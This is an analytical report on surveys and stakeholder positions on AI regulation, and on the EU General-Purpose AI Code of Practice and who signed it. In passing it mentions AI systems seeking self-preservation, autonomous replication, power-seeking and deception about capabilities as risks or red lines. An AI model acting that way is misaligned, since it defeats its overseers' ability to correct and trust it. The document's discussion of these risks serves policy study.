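A split of 52.6% to 47.4% could mean that nearly everyone is close to indifferent, or that two committed camps are almost the same size. Some of the evidence suggests indifference. People chose the proposal shown first 55.8% of the time, so a proposal's position influenced them more than its author did. This doesn't bias the results, since every feature appeared equally often in both positions. About 39% of respondents failed an attention check that told them to tick only "radio" and "TikTok" in a question about news. Careless answers pull the results towards 50%, but preferences were only slightly stronger among people who passed the check.

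The preference for government also grew during the survey. It was 4.0 points stronger in the second area people considered than in the first, and 2.9 points stronger in the third than in the first. Since the average gap was also 2.9 points, the gap in the first area must have been only about half a point. Many people may have formed a view on who should develop the rules while answering.

### Differences between countries

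The averages combine countries with quite different preferences. The table gives the gaps in percentage points. A positive number means the first option in the heading had more support, and "ns" means not statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Country | Safety over innovation | Government over firms | International over national |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 9.3 | −2.6 | 4.6 |
| China | 1.3 (ns) | 10.5 | −4.0 |
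| Germany | 21.0 | 5.7 | 4.2 |
| India | 3.0 (ns) | 1.6 (ns) | 5.4 |
| South Africa | 14.2 | −3.0 (ns) | 7.0 |
| United Kingdom | 22.2 | 5.2 | 3.4 |
| United States | 16.8 | 2.8 | 0.4 (ns) |

The preference for government regulation over self-regulation was by far the strongest in China, while Brazilians leaned slightly towards self-regulation. A simple average of the other six countries, excluding China, puts government regulation ahead by only about 1.6 points, so the claim that people around the world prefer public regulation depends a good deal on China. Chinese respondents also preferred national rules to international ones, and Americans had no clear preference between the two. Without China, the preference for international rules rises to about 4.2 points.

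Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people turn to private regulators where the state is less equipped to govern a complex technology, and that people in the two leading AI powers have less to gain from sharing control. Both explanations fit the table, but seven countries are too few to test them. Chinese respondents may also have been reluctant to choose against their government, even in an anonymous survey.

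Preferences also varied by area of use. People had no clear preference between government and firms for AI in the workplace, but favoured government by 4.6 points in policing and 3.4 points in warfare. Support for international rules was strongest in warfare, at 5.0 points, compared with about 2 points in the other two areas. Someone asked about AI in general might be thinking of any of these uses.

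Political ideology made little difference. People who saw AI as risky preferred safety more strongly than others did, but their views on who should develop the rules were not very different, so seeing AI as risky doesn't necessarily lead to support for government regulation.

Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that the major powers' policies systematically diverge from public preferences, and that the American approach diverges most. The evidence is good on safety, which Americans preferred by 16.8 points, but weaker on self-regulation, where the American gap was 2.8 points. There is no evidence that Americans object to a national approach.

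### What do Americans think about international control?

American opinion on international control looks different from survey to survey. In every country that Gillespie and colleagues surveyed, including the US, at least 60% of people endorsed international regulation. In the conjoint experiment, Americans were split almost evenly between international and national rules. These results are compatible because a person can approve of both without preferring either.

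In the third survey, reported in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) asked 2,000 American adults whom they would trust with advanced AI. The respondents came from a panel run by RAND, a research organisation, and answered in March and April 2025. They were first asked how important it is that a responsible entity monitor and oversee AI systems that rival or exceed human abilities. On a ten-point scale, 78% answered 6 or higher and 48% gave the maximum.

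They then asked whom people would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable systems, and allowed only one answer. The options were the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, "no oversight necessary" and "none of the above". The most common answer was "none of the above". Among people who chose a substantive option, more than half picked one of the two partnerships.

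Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as having no opinion. But the answer could also mean that a person trusts none of these institutions, or thinks that nobody should operate such a system. The survey didn't offer a ban or a pause, so supporters of either had no other answer that fit their view. These interpretations have very different policy implications, and the data cannot distinguish between them.

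Operating an AI system is also different from regulating one, so a person might trust a company to run a model under government supervision, or want the government to write the rules without running any models itself. In the Melbourne survey, 64% of people in advanced economies had at least moderate confidence in big technology companies to develop and use AI in the public interest, compared with 58% for their own government. Yet across all 47 countries, slightly more people wanted government to regulate AI than wanted industry to.

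The RAND survey is still useful because it covered the most capable systems, whereas the conjoint experiment covered workplaces, policing and warfare. It also shows that people can support both American leadership in AI and international control. Seventy-two per cent of respondents rated the importance of American leadership at 6 or above, and the same share rated their concern about Chinese leadership that highly.

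People who attached more importance to monitoring were more likely to choose a multinational partnership. Each extra point on the ten-point scale raised the odds of choosing one, rather than "none of the above", by about 23%. Each extra point of concern about China raised the odds of choosing the US government by about 14% and private firms by about 11%, but had no significant effect on support for a multinational partnership.

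### Trust in the powers that would make the rules

"International regulation" sounds less abstract once people consider which governments would be involved. According to Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI*, which covers 25 countries, a median of 53% of adults trust the EU to regulate AI effectively and 34% do not. The corresponding figures are 37% and 48% for the United States, and 27% and 60% for China. (Half the countries lie above each median and half below, whatever their populations.)

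The EU's lead is consistent with the preference for safety in the conjoint experiment, but it doesn't show that people have studied the AI Act and approve of it. Much of what Pew Research Center measured is probably general sympathy for the EU, the US or China. In Poland, 61% of people with a favourable view of the EU trust it to regulate AI, compared with 17% of those with an unfavourable view. In Turkey, 57% of people who view the US favourably trust it to regulate AI, compared with 12% of those who don't.

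Americans trust the EU to regulate AI about as much as they trust their own country, at 43% and 44%. Trust in the United States is higher among Republicans and people who lean Republican, at 54%, than on the Democratic side, at 36%. Only 13% of Americans trust China to regulate AI. Americans who like the idea of rules "agreed internationally by many countries", as the conjoint experiment described them, might therefore be less keen on rules negotiated with China. Researchers could test this by naming the participating countries in the proposals.

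### Answering without knowing the law

In the Melbourne survey, 83% of respondents were not aware of any law, regulation or government policy that applied to AI in their country. Awareness ranged from 5% in the Czech Republic to 49% in China. It was no higher in countries covered by the EU AI Act than in other advanced economies, although the Act had already entered into force. Gillespie and colleagues point out that the Act's first practical obligations began only in February 2025, just after the survey ended, so awareness may have risen since.

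Low awareness matters most for opinions on whether current law is adequate. Forty-three per cent of respondents (36% in the Czech Republic) rated existing laws and safeguards as adequate, more than twice the share who knew of any. Some may have assumed that ordinary consumer or privacy law protects them, which can be reasonable, and others may trust their government. People who called the law inadequate may also not have known what it already requires. The 43% is therefore better evidence of public confidence than of whether the law has gaps.

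This objection applies less to preferences about who should regulate. Someone who has never read a statute can still sensibly want the government, not a company, to decide what counts as a safe product. But it is harder to judge whether co-regulation is better than a dedicated regulator without knowing what either would do, and the extra neutral answers about the dedicated regulator may reflect that difficulty.

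In the conjoint experiment, about 23% of respondents correctly answered three factual questions about AI, one of which was to identify Anthropic as an AI company. These better-informed respondents favoured government over firms more strongly than the rest did, but had a similar preference for safety. Respondents with a university-level education, a high income and a professional or managerial job also leaned further towards government, by 8.6 points, than those with none of these advantages, and cared less about safety relative to innovation.

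People who know more about AI tend to be more educated and have higher incomes, and Lundgren and Tallberg did not vary knowledge at random. Their results therefore do not show that teaching people about AI would make them favour government regulation. A better test would describe a real law and a real company policy to a random half of the respondents and compare their choices with those of the other half.

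## What do researchers and civil society groups want, and why?

AI researchers know far more about the technology than the public does, but not necessarily more about how a regulator or a treaty works. Civil society groups often know more than the public about regulation and treaties, but not necessarily about the technology. People in both groups have little confidence in self-regulation, but they disagree about which harms matter most and therefore about what should replace it.

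### Whom researchers would put in charge

In July and August 2023, the news organisation Axios, with the polling firm Generation Lab and Syracuse University, surveyed 213 professors at 65 of the 100 leading US computer science programmes. When asked who should regulate AI, 37% chose a federal agency, 22% a global organisation or treaty, 16% Congress, 4% the White House and 3% the private sector (Axios, *Exclusive survey*, 2023).

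Three per cent of 213 is only six or seven people. American federal institutions together received 57%, well over twice the share for a global body. International law came first in the Melbourne survey of the public, but people there could endorse as many regulators as they liked. Many of the leading developers are American, so a professor in the US could reasonably expect a federal agency to regulate them without a treaty.

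The professors agreed much less about what a regulator should do. Generation Lab offered them strategies such as liability frameworks and requirements to keep a human in the loop, and no more than 16% chose any one of them. About one in six said that nobody should regulate AI or that nobody can.

An earlier survey, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), covered 524 researchers who had published at leading machine learning conferences. They had high trust in international and scientific organisations and moderate trust in most Western technology companies. The two surveys don't establish that opinion had changed by 2023, because a person can moderately trust a company and still want it regulated.

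### Academics and company staff

McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 1,013 AI experts in the US for Pew Research Center between August and October 2024. They recruited people who had written or presented papers at 21 conferences, some of them on policy and ethics. Fifty-six per cent worried more that the US government would not go far enough in regulating AI than that it would go too far.

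Yet most of the experts had little or no confidence that the government would regulate AI effectively (53%) or that companies would develop and use it responsibly (55%). Their answers depended partly on where they worked.

| Little or no confidence in | University staff | Company staff |
|---|---|---|
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 60% | 39% |
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 56% | 48% |

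University staff doubted companies and government about equally, while company staff had more doubts about government. Even among company staff, nearly four in ten lacked confidence in companies, but the share was 21 percentage points higher among university staff. This gap may exist because company staff know about safeguards that outsiders can't see, because they are reluctant to criticise their employers, or because the people who most distrust companies have chosen not to work for them.

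People can want regulation while doubting the regulator. One academic told McClain and colleagues that the politicians at congressional hearings "don't understand it at all", but still thought regulation was very important. Policymakers in the EY survey took a similar position.

### What researchers worry about

The largest of these surveys covers more countries but has less on regulation. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed answers given by 4,260 researchers in June and July 2024. The team, at University College London (UCL), emailed 99,516 people who had posted AI papers to an online repository. The reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the questionnaire, but the answers analysed come from about 4% of those invited.

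Two-thirds of the researchers surveyed agreed that the people who create AI systems should be responsible for the systems' real-world impacts. A majority also thought that the technology industry has too big a role in setting research priorities. Only a quarter would let companies train models on any publicly available text or images, while more than 65% wanted either explicit permission from creators or a way for them to opt out. Researchers in industry were almost as likely as academics to insist on explicit permission (43% against 47%).

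None of these questions covered whether a law should impose the duty. "Responsible" might mean liable in court or only that developers ought to feel answerable. *Visions, values, voices* (2025), the team's full report on the survey, notes that the public and researchers differ on who should ensure that people use AI safely. It also finds that researchers want to involve the public "downstream, not upstream", which gives people a say over how AI is used but little over what gets built.

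Four in ten respondents disagreed that AI should be developed as quickly as possible, while 29% agreed, according to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025). Tech Brew notes that the survey predates reasoning models, so opinions may have changed.

The UCL team also asked people what one thing worried them most about AI, and sorted 3,718 written answers into categories. Malicious use was the most common (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Only 3.4% named existential risk, the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a similarly irreversible disaster. O'Donovan and colleagues take this as a sign that existential risk gets too much attention in policy and the media.

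The 3.4% probably understates concern about catastrophe. People could name only their greatest worry, and the team put "alignment and control", "advanced AI", "safety" and "disempowerment" in separate categories from existential risk. Adding them all together gives 12% at most, since an answer placed in two or three categories would be counted more than once. Some who wrote about malicious use may also have had biological weapons in mind, but most researchers still named other concerns.

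Karanam observes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that this emphasis on how people use AI fits with technology optimists' calls to regulate uses instead of development. But the same researchers mostly hold developers responsible for outcomes, and many may want rules for both use and development.

### How 44 organisations ranked ten measures

*10 AI Governance Priorities* (Jeanmaire, Galissaire and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct ranking of what civil society groups want. Two think tanks, The Future Society and Renaissance Numérique, produced it after the Paris AI summit of February 2025. At a workshop in Paris, 61 participants proposed measures, which the think tanks condensed to 15 and then to ten. Over the next two weeks, 44 advocacy groups, think tanks and research institutes ranked the ten. A first place earned ten points, a second place nine,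 and so on.

| Measure | Average score |
|---|---|
| Legally binding "red lines" that prohibit certain high-risk or uncontrollable systems | 7.25 |
| Compulsory independent audits of general-purpose AI, with penalties | 6.52 |
| Crisis management and rapid response | 5.98 |
| Protection for whistleblowers | 5.27 |
| A strong role for civil society, including groups from the Global South | 4.73 |
| Support for the network of AI safety and security institutes | 4.36 |
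| Regular independent scientific reports | 4.21 |
| "AI for Good" collaborations in areas such as health and climate | 3.77 |
| Sustainability, equity and labour protections | 3.57 |
| Regular high-level AI summits | 3.16 |

The organisations ranked enforceable rules highest and summits, which produce mostly soft law, lowest. Self-regulation was not on the list, so they could not reject it. They also could not say whether they preferred audits by a state regulator or by private firms.

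Jeanmaire and colleagues call these figures consensus scores, but an average can hide disagreement. Red lines would score about 7.25 whether every organisation placed them third or fourth, or two-thirds placed them first and the rest put them near the bottom. The ten scores average only 4.9, whereas complete rankings would average 5.5, so some organisations left measures unranked. A low score may therefore partly reflect omissions.

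The organisers reached the anonymous respondents through their own networks, and acknowledge that 44 organisations can't represent all of civil society. Most groups have no developed position on AI rules. *Advocating for AI Accountability and Governance* reports on a 2026 survey by CIVICUS, a global alliance of civil society organisations, which received 293 responses from its members and also interviewed seven experts. Only 17% of respondents said that their organisations try to influence how others develop, use or regulate AI. About a third would like to, and nearly half do no such work.

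Shortages of money and expertise were common obstacles. A Nigerian respondent said that the country lacked experts who could audit AI systems for bias, which made it hard to challenge the organisations using them. *Pathways to inclusion*, a policy brief, finds that groups from Africa, Asia, Latin America and other parts of the "Global Majority" are under-represented where governments and companies make the critical decisions. A ranking dominated by specialist groups may give too little weight to the concerns of these under-represented groups.

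The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), which works on civic freedoms, has drawn stronger conclusions about what stakeholders want. *AI policy, message delivered* (2021) interprets the Council of Europe's 2021 consultation rather than a survey by ECNL itself. Civil society supplied 31% of the responses, more than any other group, after campaigners had publicised the consultation. This helps to explain why the totals leaned so heavily towards binding rules.

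ECNL reads the consultation results as overwhelming support for regulating AI at every level of risk. It says that 58% wanted legal regulation even for systems with low risk and low probability of harm. But the Council's secretariat reported that figure for systems with low risk and *high* probability, and did not ask about the combination ECNL describes. The consultation therefore supports ECNL's demand for additional rules on all AI systems less strongly than ECNL suggests.

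### The principled case against self-regulation

Critics of self-regulation often begin with developers' conflict of interest. A developer bears the cost of a strict test, including any delay to a profitable product, while other people bear much of the harm if the test is too weak. Commercial pressure can influence even honest staff when they decide how long to search for a dangerous capability and whether an ambiguous result counts as a pass. "We must not allow AI companies to grade their own homework," David Harris of the University of California, Berkeley, told Jeanmaire and colleagues. Harris wants external auditors to be certified as competent and neutral.

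This is a good argument against making the company the only judge of its own safety, but it doesn't show that the state must write the rules or do the testing. Private auditors might be enough, although an auditor who depends on developers for business has a milder form of the same conflict of interest.

The lack of a remedy is a better argument for binding law in particular. If a bank's software wrongly refuses someone a loan, that person normally can't enforce a code of conduct that the software's developer signed. A statute can give the person a right to an explanation, an appeal or compensation. One respondent told CIVICUS that people whom AI systems harm often lack both the technical knowledge and the legal means to demand redress. An audit wouldn't solve this unless someone had a duty to act on its findings.

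Compensation comes too late for some harms. *Great (public) expectations* (Parker, 2025) argues that AI should be "safe before sale". Parker, who works at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, expects such a requirement to make the public more confident about using AI. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who leads the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, wants developers to show with high confidence that their systems will never behave in certain prohibited ways. This would reverse the usual burden of proof, since a regulator could stop a release without first proving that the system is dangerous.

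Outsiders also can't easily check what companies do. In the CIVICUS survey, 45% of respondents named a lack of transparency about when and how organisations use AI as an obstacle to oversight, and 38% named developers' secrecy about how their systems work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that third parties evaluate frontier developers against relevant standards and verify their safety and security claims, using "deep, secure access to non-public information". Developers could grant this access voluntarily by contract, but only a legal duty would compel those that refuse. Protecting whistleblowers addresses the same problem, because an employee may know about a skipped test that no outsider would think to ask about.

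These arguments all concern what other people could do if a company broke a promise, so they do not depend on how many promises companies have already broken.

### Researchers and campaigners with doubts about regulation

Some researchers accept regulation in principle but don't want it yet. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) surveyed AI researchers and the public about AI that has subjective experience, meaning that there is something it is like to be the system. Seventy-eight per cent of the researchers disagreed that governments should never regulate such systems. But they split almost evenly on immediate regulation, with 41% in favour and 40% against, and 66% of the researchers opposed a ban. Among the public, 66% wanted immediate regulation. The subject is unusual, so these figures don't measure opinion on AI safety law, but they show how much support for regulation can depend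 on whether the question is about regulating immediately.

The argument for waiting is that early rules may lock in tests that soon become obsolete, or address dangers that turn out to be imaginary. One researcher in the UCL survey feared "poorly thought out policy making resulting from hype and misconceptions". But harms can occur in the meantime, and a richer industry may be harder to regulate later. Co-regulation is a partial answer, because a legislature can set the duty early and leave the technical details to a code that is easier to revise.

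Other sceptics fear regulatory capture, in which companies gain influence over the body meant to supervise them. In 2026 the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, surveyed 350 foreign policy experts about the world in 2035. Capture was among their top concerns, and only 5% expected courts, regulators and other domestic institutions to keep up with AI, according to Brandt and Segal, in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*. These are forecasts rather than preferences. For example, CFR's *AI Global Order Survey* asked who was "most likely" to set global standards, not who should.

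In Axios' *Expert survey* (2023), 56% of the computer science professors surveyed described AI executives as disingenuous in their calls for regulation. A large company may support a licence or an expensive audit partly because smaller competitors can't afford one. But fear that companies will capture regulators is a better reason to give regulators secure funding and open procedures than to prefer self-regulation, under which companies write the rules themselves. The Commissioner for Human Rights at the Council of Europe (2026) recommended funding both oversight authorities and civil society's participation. MLex's *AI rules need public input to avoid legitimacy crisis* (2026) reports that researchers and campaigners at a UN event in July asked for more public input into AI rules, partly because powerful companies and states are lobbying on both sides.

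The problem is harder where citizens have reason to fear the state. Disha Verma, who works on technology policy in India, told CIVICUS that new regulatory powers could help an authoritarian government surveil people and restrict speech, but that leaving companies unregulated was dangerous too. Verma called it "a lose-lose situation for the citizens". Someone in this position might want courts and constitutional rights to constrain the government's use of AI before a ministry gains power over private developers.

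Supporters of open models also object that some laws could reserve the market for the companies whose power they want to reduce. Most researchers in the UCL survey agreed that advanced AI models should be open source, although the survey did not define the term. Several respondents worried that a few companies control the necessary data and computing power, and one complained that only rich organisations can afford to train large models. If developers publish a model's weights, universities and small firms can study and adapt it without asking permission. But these developers would find it almost impossible to obey a law that required them to monitor their users or withdraw a model after an accident.

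But the features that make open models useful to researchers also let other users remove the models' safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies. A supporter of open models can, without contradiction, favour strict laws on what people do with AI and oppose a licence requirement for releasing it. Such laws deal fairly well with an employer who discriminates, because authorities can locate and fine the employer, but they are less likely to stop a terrorist in another country.

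### Human rights or catastrophe?

Both researchers and campaigners are divided most sharply over whether to concentrate on human rights or on catastrophe. The critics in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argue that speculation about extinction distracts from regulating discrimination, violations of privacy and harm to workers. A British expert in Oxford Sparks' *Risks, regulation* thought it wrong to focus on long-term risks "when people are not feeling safe at the moment".

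People who focus on catastrophe reply that society can compensate the victims of an unfair decision and correct the law afterwards, but can't recover from extinction. They argue that even a modest probability of extinction justifies acting before the evidence is complete. The two sides disagree about that probability and about whether anyone can estimate it usefully. O'Donovan and colleagues criticise an earlier survey for asking researchers to estimate it numerically, because they think the question conceals uncertainty and excludes other ways of describing risk.

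Differences in knowledge may contribute to disagreement among experts. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the least concerned experts were also the least familiar with concepts from AI safety research, including ideas about why an advanced system might try to preserve itself. A survey taken at one time can't show whether learning these concepts makes people more worried or worried people are more likely to seek them out.

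The camps can support the same measure while meaning different things by it. The top-ranked measure in the survey of 44 organisations was a ban on "high-risk or uncontrollable AI systems incompatible with human rights obligations", which covers concerns of both camps. Jeanmaire and colleagues illustrate it with an earlier statement by scientists against autonomous replication, power-seeking, help with weapons of mass destruction, harmful cyberattacks and deception about capabilities. ECNL wants a full ban, without exceptions, on systems that violate human rights or undermine democracy. Respondents to the consultation it cites saw the greatest danger in scoring individuals and in police use of facial recognition. A government could adopt either list and address almost none of the other camp's concerns.

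Rights-focused groups tend to prioritize binding national or European law that covers both AI developers and the public bodies and companies that use AI. ECNL asks for mandatory human rights impact assessments to replace companies' self-assessments, and for affected people to take part in monitoring. Testing models before release does less to advance these aims.

Groups focused on catastrophe can accept a much narrower law, because only a few companies build frontier models. They prioritise emergency powers, as well as testing and outside audits before release. Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, wants governments to have legal powers to intervene in an AI crisis. These groups also have a stronger reason to want an international framework. A national law against biased hiring software protects that country's workers whatever other countries do,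 but a national law against building an uncontrollable system can't protect them if a developer abroad builds one. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on such risks, emphasises a poll on who should determine the course of advanced AI, in which Americans ranked international scientific organisations first, just ahead of national agencies.

Some rights-focused groups reject the premise that society should try to make very large models safe. AlgorithmWatch's *AI Action Summit in Paris* calls for smaller, targeted systems in the public interest instead of general-purpose models "in the hands of a handful of tech companies". Verma told CIVICUS that funders readily support work on safety institutes, red lines and guardrails, but that there is no money for researchers who ask whether policing or welfare needs AI at all. On this view, a rigorous audit of a frontier model could be counterproductive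 if it made the model seem legitimate.

Independent audits, which came second in the survey of 44 organisations, are a more promising basis for cooperation. The proposal covered bias and transparency as well as companies' safety commitments, so both camps had a reason to rank it highly. They would still have to agree on what the auditors should examine. Auditors need records of real decisions about people to check for discrimination, but they need access to a model before its release to test whether it could help with biological weapons.

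## Why do AI companies favour codes of conduct, and which rules do they accept?

Most large AI developers accept a general duty to manage serious risks, and many have signed a code that helps them show compliance with a binding law. They rarely argue in public against all regulation, and object mainly to laws that specify details, such as which test to run or how long to wait before a release.

### The case companies make

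Developers' engineers have seen training data, failed experiments and versions without safeguards that outsiders haven't, so they can often design a better test than a legislator could. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues gave a similar reason for letting companies devise the safeguards. Anthropic, announcing in July 2025 that it intended to sign the EU's code, added that "third-party organizations like the Frontier Model Forum" translate technical insights into policy. But the Forum is an association of frontier developers, including Anthropic, so it is not really a third party as an outside auditor is. Expertise is a good reason to let companies propose the tests, but not to make them the only judges of the results. Part of their advantage comes from secrecy and would shrink if outside testers had the same access.

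Companies can also revise their own rules quickly. Anthropic refined its safety framework several times in the two years after first publishing it. In one case it clarified which attackers its security standard was meant to stop, because it understood the threats better. A legislature might take years to make the same correction. Critics usually reply that a company can weaken a safeguard just as easily, perhaps just before releasing a profitable model. A code can reduce this danger by requiring companies to explain each change to a regulator.

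Anthropic notes that the industry is still developing best practices for assessing the most serious risks, and that different risks need different methods. If a law prescribed a particular test, developers might have to keep running it after researchers had found it misleading, and a pass could give false reassurance. This is a strong argument against writing test procedures into law, but a weaker one against a legal duty to test. It also counts against the companies, because immature methods make their own safety assurances less reliable.

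Compliance can cost small firms proportionately more. If testing a model and documenting the results cost €3 million, a firm with annual revenue of €30 million would spend 10% of it, while a firm with €10 billion would spend 0.03%. In *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe*, OpenAI asks for compliance to be as simple as possible for European start-ups. Legislators can address much of this problem by exempting small firms or less capable models, but an exemption is risky if a small firm builds a dangerous model.

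The last argument concerns international competition. Google warns in *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* that slow approvals, departures from EU copyright law and requirements that expose trade secrets could discourage companies from developing and releasing models in Europe. It also says that AI could add €1.4 trillion a year to Europe's economy by 2034, but that is an estimate of AI's total contribution, not of the cost of the rules. The AI Act also applies to American and Chinese developers that sell in the EU, so it doesn't favour them over European developers within that market. Google has a stronger argument about users, who may get new models later than people elsewhere, and about developers that would have to reveal valuable methods.

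### What signing the EU's code does

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a compromise on several of these points. According to the European Commission, thirteen independent experts led the drafting, which involved more than 1,400 participants and three rounds of consultation. Two chapters, on transparency and copyright, are for all providers of general-purpose models, while the third, on safety and security, is only for providers of models with "systemic risk". The AI Act presumes that a model is capable of posing such a risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53.

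A company that signs the Code of Practice must still obey the AI Act. The safety chapter, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), states that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. But following it does make compliance easier to demonstrate. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, when overseeing signatories, officials will focus on whether they keep to the Code. A company that doesn't sign must report its own measures and explain how they satisfy the Act, for instance by comparing them with the Code's. It may also receive more requests for information and for access to its models.

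During the first year, the EU's AI Office would also treat signatories as acting in good faith if they had not yet implemented every commitment. That period ended on 2 August 2026, and the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

### What the safety chapter requires

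A signatory with a systemic-risk model first writes a Safety and Security Framework, which resembles the frontier safety frameworks that developers already had. It gives the AI Office an unredacted copy. Before releasing a model, it then has to:

1. Identify the risks. Every such signatory must consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must also look for others.
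2. Analyse each risk, partly by testing the model. The testers need adequate time (the Code suggests at least 20 business days for most risks) and, where appropriate, access to the version with the fewest safeguards. Independent external evaluators must test the model too, unless it is at least as safe as one that qualifies as a reference or the company fails to appoint qualified evaluators.
3. Decide whether the risks are acceptable, using criteria that the company has set in its framework and leaving a margin for error.
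4. Add safeguards and repeat the assessment if the risks are not acceptable.
5. Send the AI Office a report that justifies the decision to release the model.

Signatories to the Code of Practice must report five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Random selection makes it harder for a company to show only flattering examples. Once a model is released, signatories have two days to report an incident that disrupts critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death.

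The Code doesn't specify how much risk is too much, so Step 3 leaves that decision to the company. But the company has to defend its decision to a regulator, and its framework must be "state of the art", which the Code defines as going beyond best practice. A signatory would therefore find it harder to justify weakening its framework than a developer covered only by SB 53 would, provided the AI Office has enough expert staff to challenge it.

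The Code also recognises that a company may achieve equal or superior safety by other means, which addresses much of the worry that it would lock in immature tests. The AI Office will review the text at least every two years, which is faster than most legislation but still slow compared with how often developers release models.

### Who signed, and why

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories in September 2026. Kroet (2025) had reported 26 early signatories in August 2025. Companies can withdraw at any time. Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the first to sign and were still listed in September 2026.

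The safety chapter has less support than the number of signatures suggests. Only a few providers have models powerful enough for it to apply, so signing it requires little of many of the others. The largest developers' decisions are better evidence of support. The table compares these decisions with the same companies' responses to a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September 2026.

| Company | EU code, September 2026 | White House accord |
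|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed in full | Signed |
| Google | Signed in full | Signed |
| OpenAI | Signed in full | Signed |
| Amazon | Signed in full | Did not sign |
| Microsoft | Signed in full | Did not sign |
| xAI | Safety chapter only | Signed |
| Meta | Refused | Signed |

Anthropic and OpenAI both presented the Code as an extension of what they already did. Anthropic said that the required frameworks build on its own policy, and OpenAI said that signing reinforced measures it had pioneered. The Code probably required little extra of these companies, and it would bring competitors closer to their practices. OpenAI was still unenthusiastic about regulation in general, complaining that regulation had too often been the focus in Europe.

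Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Reuters (in a report reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre) that the company would probably sign the Code, and he welcomed the AI Office's "direct engagement" with industry. Signatories have since set up a taskforce, which the AI Office chairs, to help apply the Code consistently. Companies can use its meetings to explain technical problems, but also to argue regularly for lenient interpretations.

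xAI accepted the part on safety and rejected the rest. In a statement quoted in The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), it called the copyright provisions "clearly over-reach" and other requirements "profoundly detrimental to innovation". Copyright was also among Google's main complaints. For some developers, then, the most objectionable rules were not about catastrophic risk at all, but about the material that they use to train models. xAI still has to comply with the Act's rules on copyright and transparency, and must show this in some other way.

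Meta refused to sign the Code, saying that it created legal uncertainty and that some of its measures went far beyond the AI Act, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says It Won’t Sign EU’s AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025). The Commission says the Code adds no obligations, because a company can comply with the Act in another way. This is legally correct, but Meta's complaint has some merit in practice. If officials expect a company that refuses to sign to compare its measures with the Code's, the Code becomes the benchmark for everyone.

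Some evidence also supports the complaint about uncertainty. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published fifteen months after the Code, is entirely about how to interpret one of the safety chapter's ten commitments, on who inside a company is responsible for risk. It finds that the measure on dividing up these responsibilities needs the most clarification. However, flexible rules nearly always leave some uncertainty, so companies that want room to choose their own methods can't expect the text to settle every case in advance.

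The French developer Mistral was among the companies that asked the EU to delay the AI Act by two years, according to The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*. The Commission declined, and Mistral signed the Code of Practice. Its signature shows that it preferred the Code to demonstrating compliance on its own, but not that it wanted the Act to apply on time.

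Companies that sign a code of conduct can still face scrutiny from regulators. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported in November that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic, both full signatories, about safety incidents.

### What different kinds of company gain and lose

Frontier developers bear most of the direct burden of the safety chapter. They have to pay for evaluations, secure their models against theft and reveal sensitive information to the AI Office. In return, they get a more predictable regulator and, potentially, one set of procedures they can use elsewhere. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested that the chapter may indicate the norms that will shape what is expected of frontier developers worldwide. The Illinois bill that would accept adherence to the EU's safety requirements is an early example. Frontier developers would lose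 much more from a licensing system, under which a regulator could delay a release for months.

Open-weight developers have different interests because they lose control of a model once they release it. The Code's documentation commitments do not cover free, open-source models unless they pose systemic risk. Its security commitments, which aim to prevent theft, end when a developer makes the model's weights public. But the developer of an open model above the systemic-risk threshold must still assess its safety and consider how easily someone could remove its safeguards. That could seriously hinder the open release of the most capable models. Still, Mistral and IBM, which both publish model weights, signed in full, so companies that release open models don't necessarily refuse to sign.

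Start-ups benefit from different chapters depending on whether they build models or buy them. The safety chapter lets smaller providers submit less detailed reports and ask the AI Office for help with monitoring. One director may oversee risk where a large company would need a committee. A start-up that builds a product on someone else's model benefits from the transparency chapter, which normally gives the supplier 14 days to provide the necessary documentation. If the supplier followed only its own code of conduct, the start-up might have to accept whatever information the supplier offered.

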